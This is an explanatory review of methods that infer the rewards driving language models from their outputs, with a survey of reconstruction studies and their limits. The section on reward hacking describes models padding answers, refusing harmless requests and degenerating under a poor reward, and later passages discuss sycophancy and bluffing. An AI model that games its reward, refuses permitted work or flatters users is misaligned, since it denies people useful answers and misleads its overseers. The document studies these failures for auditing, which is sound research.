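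A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and chooses among the tokens by a softmax of these scores. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent that maximises causal entropy chooses in the same way, with soft Q-values in place of logits. An observer can therefore treat the logits as Q-values and work backwards to a reward for each token. This works for any language model, so it would also produce a reward that exactly reproduces the output of an untrained network with random weights, which has no aims. A reward that reproduces a model's outputs thus describes its behaviour, and the network need not represent that reward internally.

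The inferred reward is not unique either. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same number to all the logits in a state amounts to potential shaping, which here moves reward from one token to another without changing how complete responses to the same prompt compare. We therefore can't tell from the outputs which token earned the reward.

Many researchers avoid this problem by treating the whole response as a single action. They also compare the trained model π with the baseline model π₀ from which training started. Developers usually reward the model for good responses and penalise it for moving away from the baseline. If λ is the strength of the penalty and training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of response y to prompt x is

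π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x,y) = λ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the outputs don't reveal it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two models' responses determine the reward up to such a constant for each prompt. The constants don't matter when comparing answers to the same prompt, but they could if the model can influence what it is asked next, because they determine which prompts are worth reaching. The scale of the reward also depends on λ, which an outsider may not know.

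Even with λ known, a finite sample can miss the response with the highest reward. Suppose a baseline model is asked the colour of the sky and answers "blue" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time, while the trained model answers "blue" 90% of the time and "grey" 10% of the time. With λ = 1 and the constant set to zero, "blue" has a reward of log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 and "grey" has a reward of −1.39. Suppose the baseline also gives a strange answer once in a billion times, and the trained model gives it once in a million. Its reward is log 1,000 = 6.9, the highest of the three. An observer with 50,000 responses from the trained model has only about a 5% chance of seeing this answer. Yet if developers trained another model on the same reward with a quarter of the penalty, it would give the strange answer 99.7% of the time.

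### Reconstructing a known training reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text. On 500 test sentences, the new rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one.

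Reconstructing the reward was easier than discovering an unknown aim, because the researchers had already sorted the sentences into toxic and non-toxic. The reconstructions' accuracy at classifying these sentences doesn't measure how closely they copied the original reward. They classified the sentences slightly better than the original did, whereas a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes. Of the 60 rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues obtained for the smaller model, eight performed about equally well, even though some mainly rewarded harmless text and others mainly penalised toxic text.

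In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They compared pairs of completions, one from a trained model and one from its baseline, and updated the distribution over five rounds. It narrowed in each round, which shows that the estimate was settling on particular weights for the features in use, but it could also narrow if those features left out something important. The method worked less well on a vaguer aim. When the training reward was for helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's response higher in about 73% of pairs, with almost no improvement between Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

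Beigi and colleagues compared reconstructed and original rewards more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five existing reward models. Their method trains a second network to pick out one response by the trained model from among four by the baseline. The baseline probabilities and Z(x) cancel in this calculation, so the observer needs only samples from the two models. The table shows how well the reconstructed rewards agreed with the originals.

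| Training reward | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap in the top 10% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The reconstruction therefore reversed the order of between one in eight and one in six pairs. When Beigi and colleagues trained new copies of the baseline on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the copies' answers to those of the original trained models 46–49% of the time, close to the 50% expected of identical models. In a comparison of methods, direct preference optimisation came slightly closer to 50%, at 49.6% against 48.1% for the reconstructed rewards. The advantage of an explicit reward is that people can examine its parts.

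A reward that separates two models' outputs may be worse at ranking the outputs of a single model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred rewards from demonstrations to train models, using eight features including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Given a demonstration and a model's response, the rewards scored the demonstration higher about 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children. But when the rewards were used to select the best of 16 responses from the same model, a judge preferred the selected response to a random alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. The 16 responses were often similar, which may explain part of the difference.

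### What the reconstructions revealed about reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To look for it, Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature raises or lowers the reconstructed reward by a measurable amount. They then looked for features that made unusually large contributions to the reward for responses they already knew were hacked.

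The researchers found 22 such features in a model that wrote overlong answers, including padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. They found 19 in an overcautious model, including stock refusals and hedging. The combined contribution of these features distinguished hacked responses from others fairly well, with scores of 0.86 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Penalising the features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly.

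The reconstruction thus helped explain kinds of hacking the researchers already knew about. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked responses, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against hacking that nobody has anticipated. Joselowitz and colleagues also propose looking for reward hacking in reconstructed rewards, but they found none in their experiments.

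Bou and colleagues found that a poorly reconstructed reward can cause reward hacking. When they trained the baseline on the reward inferred after one round, the model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. Models trained on rewards from later rounds did not do this, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original reward.

### Value trade-offs and readable code

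Another approach fixes a short list of possible aims and infers how much weight each one has. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The language model chooses among eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". The cognitive model assumes a softmax choice based on the total

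U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre

The three terms measure how informative the description is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers inferred the weights ω from the language model's choices.

The weights inferred for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI placed more emphasis on being informative when the models reasoned before answering. In open models, the inferred weights changed most during the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of base model seemed to have a larger lasting effect on them than the feedback data or the training method. On held-out answers, the inferred weights gave an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights chosen at random. Random weights are a fairly weak baseline, and the held-out answers came from the same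 kinds of scenario and prompt as the other answers.

The method will return weights for three goals even if a model chooses its words for some other reason. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better. In one version of the task, the model also had to predict what a fictional speaker would say, so its answers could reflect what it had learned about people's manners.

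*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) makes the inferred reward readable by having a language model write it as Python code. The model writes functions that score states, based on expert demonstrations and unsuccessful behaviour, and revises them using examples they score wrongly. The researchers tested this on simulated mazes, simulated robots and the clock app on an Android phone, but did not use it to infer a language model's own aims.

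In the mazes, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for the code to separate expert states from the others perfectly on held-out data. Agents trained on the code often did as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in a new task that involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the code succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. Anyone can read such code and see what it rewards. But many different programs could fit the same demonstrations, and which one the method produces depends partly on what the language model tends to write. Sapora and colleagues also found that the method scales poorly to states described by large amounts of raw data.

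### New prompts, incentives and tools

Suppose developers train a model only on questions where the user's guess is correct. A reward for correct answers and a reward for agreeing with the user will both fit every response. They will predict the same responses to any number of new questions of this kind and differ only when a user guesses wrong. Similarly, a reward for being right and a reward for sounding right might predict the same responses until the model gets a search tool and has to choose between checking an answer and bluffing.

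The reconstruction studies tested only some of these changes. Joselowitz and colleagues found that rewording a sentence usually changed the size of its inferred reward but not the sign, while adding toxic words made the reward negative. Bou and colleagues found that uncertainty about the reward rose when they planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, and that it correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with a text's distance from the training data. An auditor can use this uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar text. But the reward was a weighted sum of features, so uncertainty about the weights produces more uncertainty about the reward when the features take extreme values. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's aims are different in unfamiliar situations. None of the three reconstructions tested whether the inferred reward could predict what the model would do with new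 incentives or tools.

When Murthy and colleagues prompted a model to be informative or to make someone feel good, the weights they inferred for it shifted more than those of people given similar goals. Weights inferred under one instruction would therefore mispredict the model's choices under another. The model's aims may change with its instructions, or it may have a steadier aim, such as following instructions, that the three weights cannot represent.

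A convincing test of reward inference would use models trained on rewards that the auditor doesn't know, including pairs of rewards that agree on ordinary prompts but differ elsewhere. The auditor would infer each reward and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts, incentives and tools before seeing them. These predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a model that only imitates the outputs. The test should also include models with no hidden reward, because the inference methods return a reward for those too.

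The experiments with toxicity classifiers and existing reward models meet part of this standard, because the researchers could check their answers against the known training reward. But they also knew which reward they were looking for. Murthy and colleagues expect a sycophantic model to put little weight on being informative or kind and a lot on appearing kind. They found this pattern in models they had told to make someone feel good, and they suggest testing their method further by checking for it in models that developers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic.
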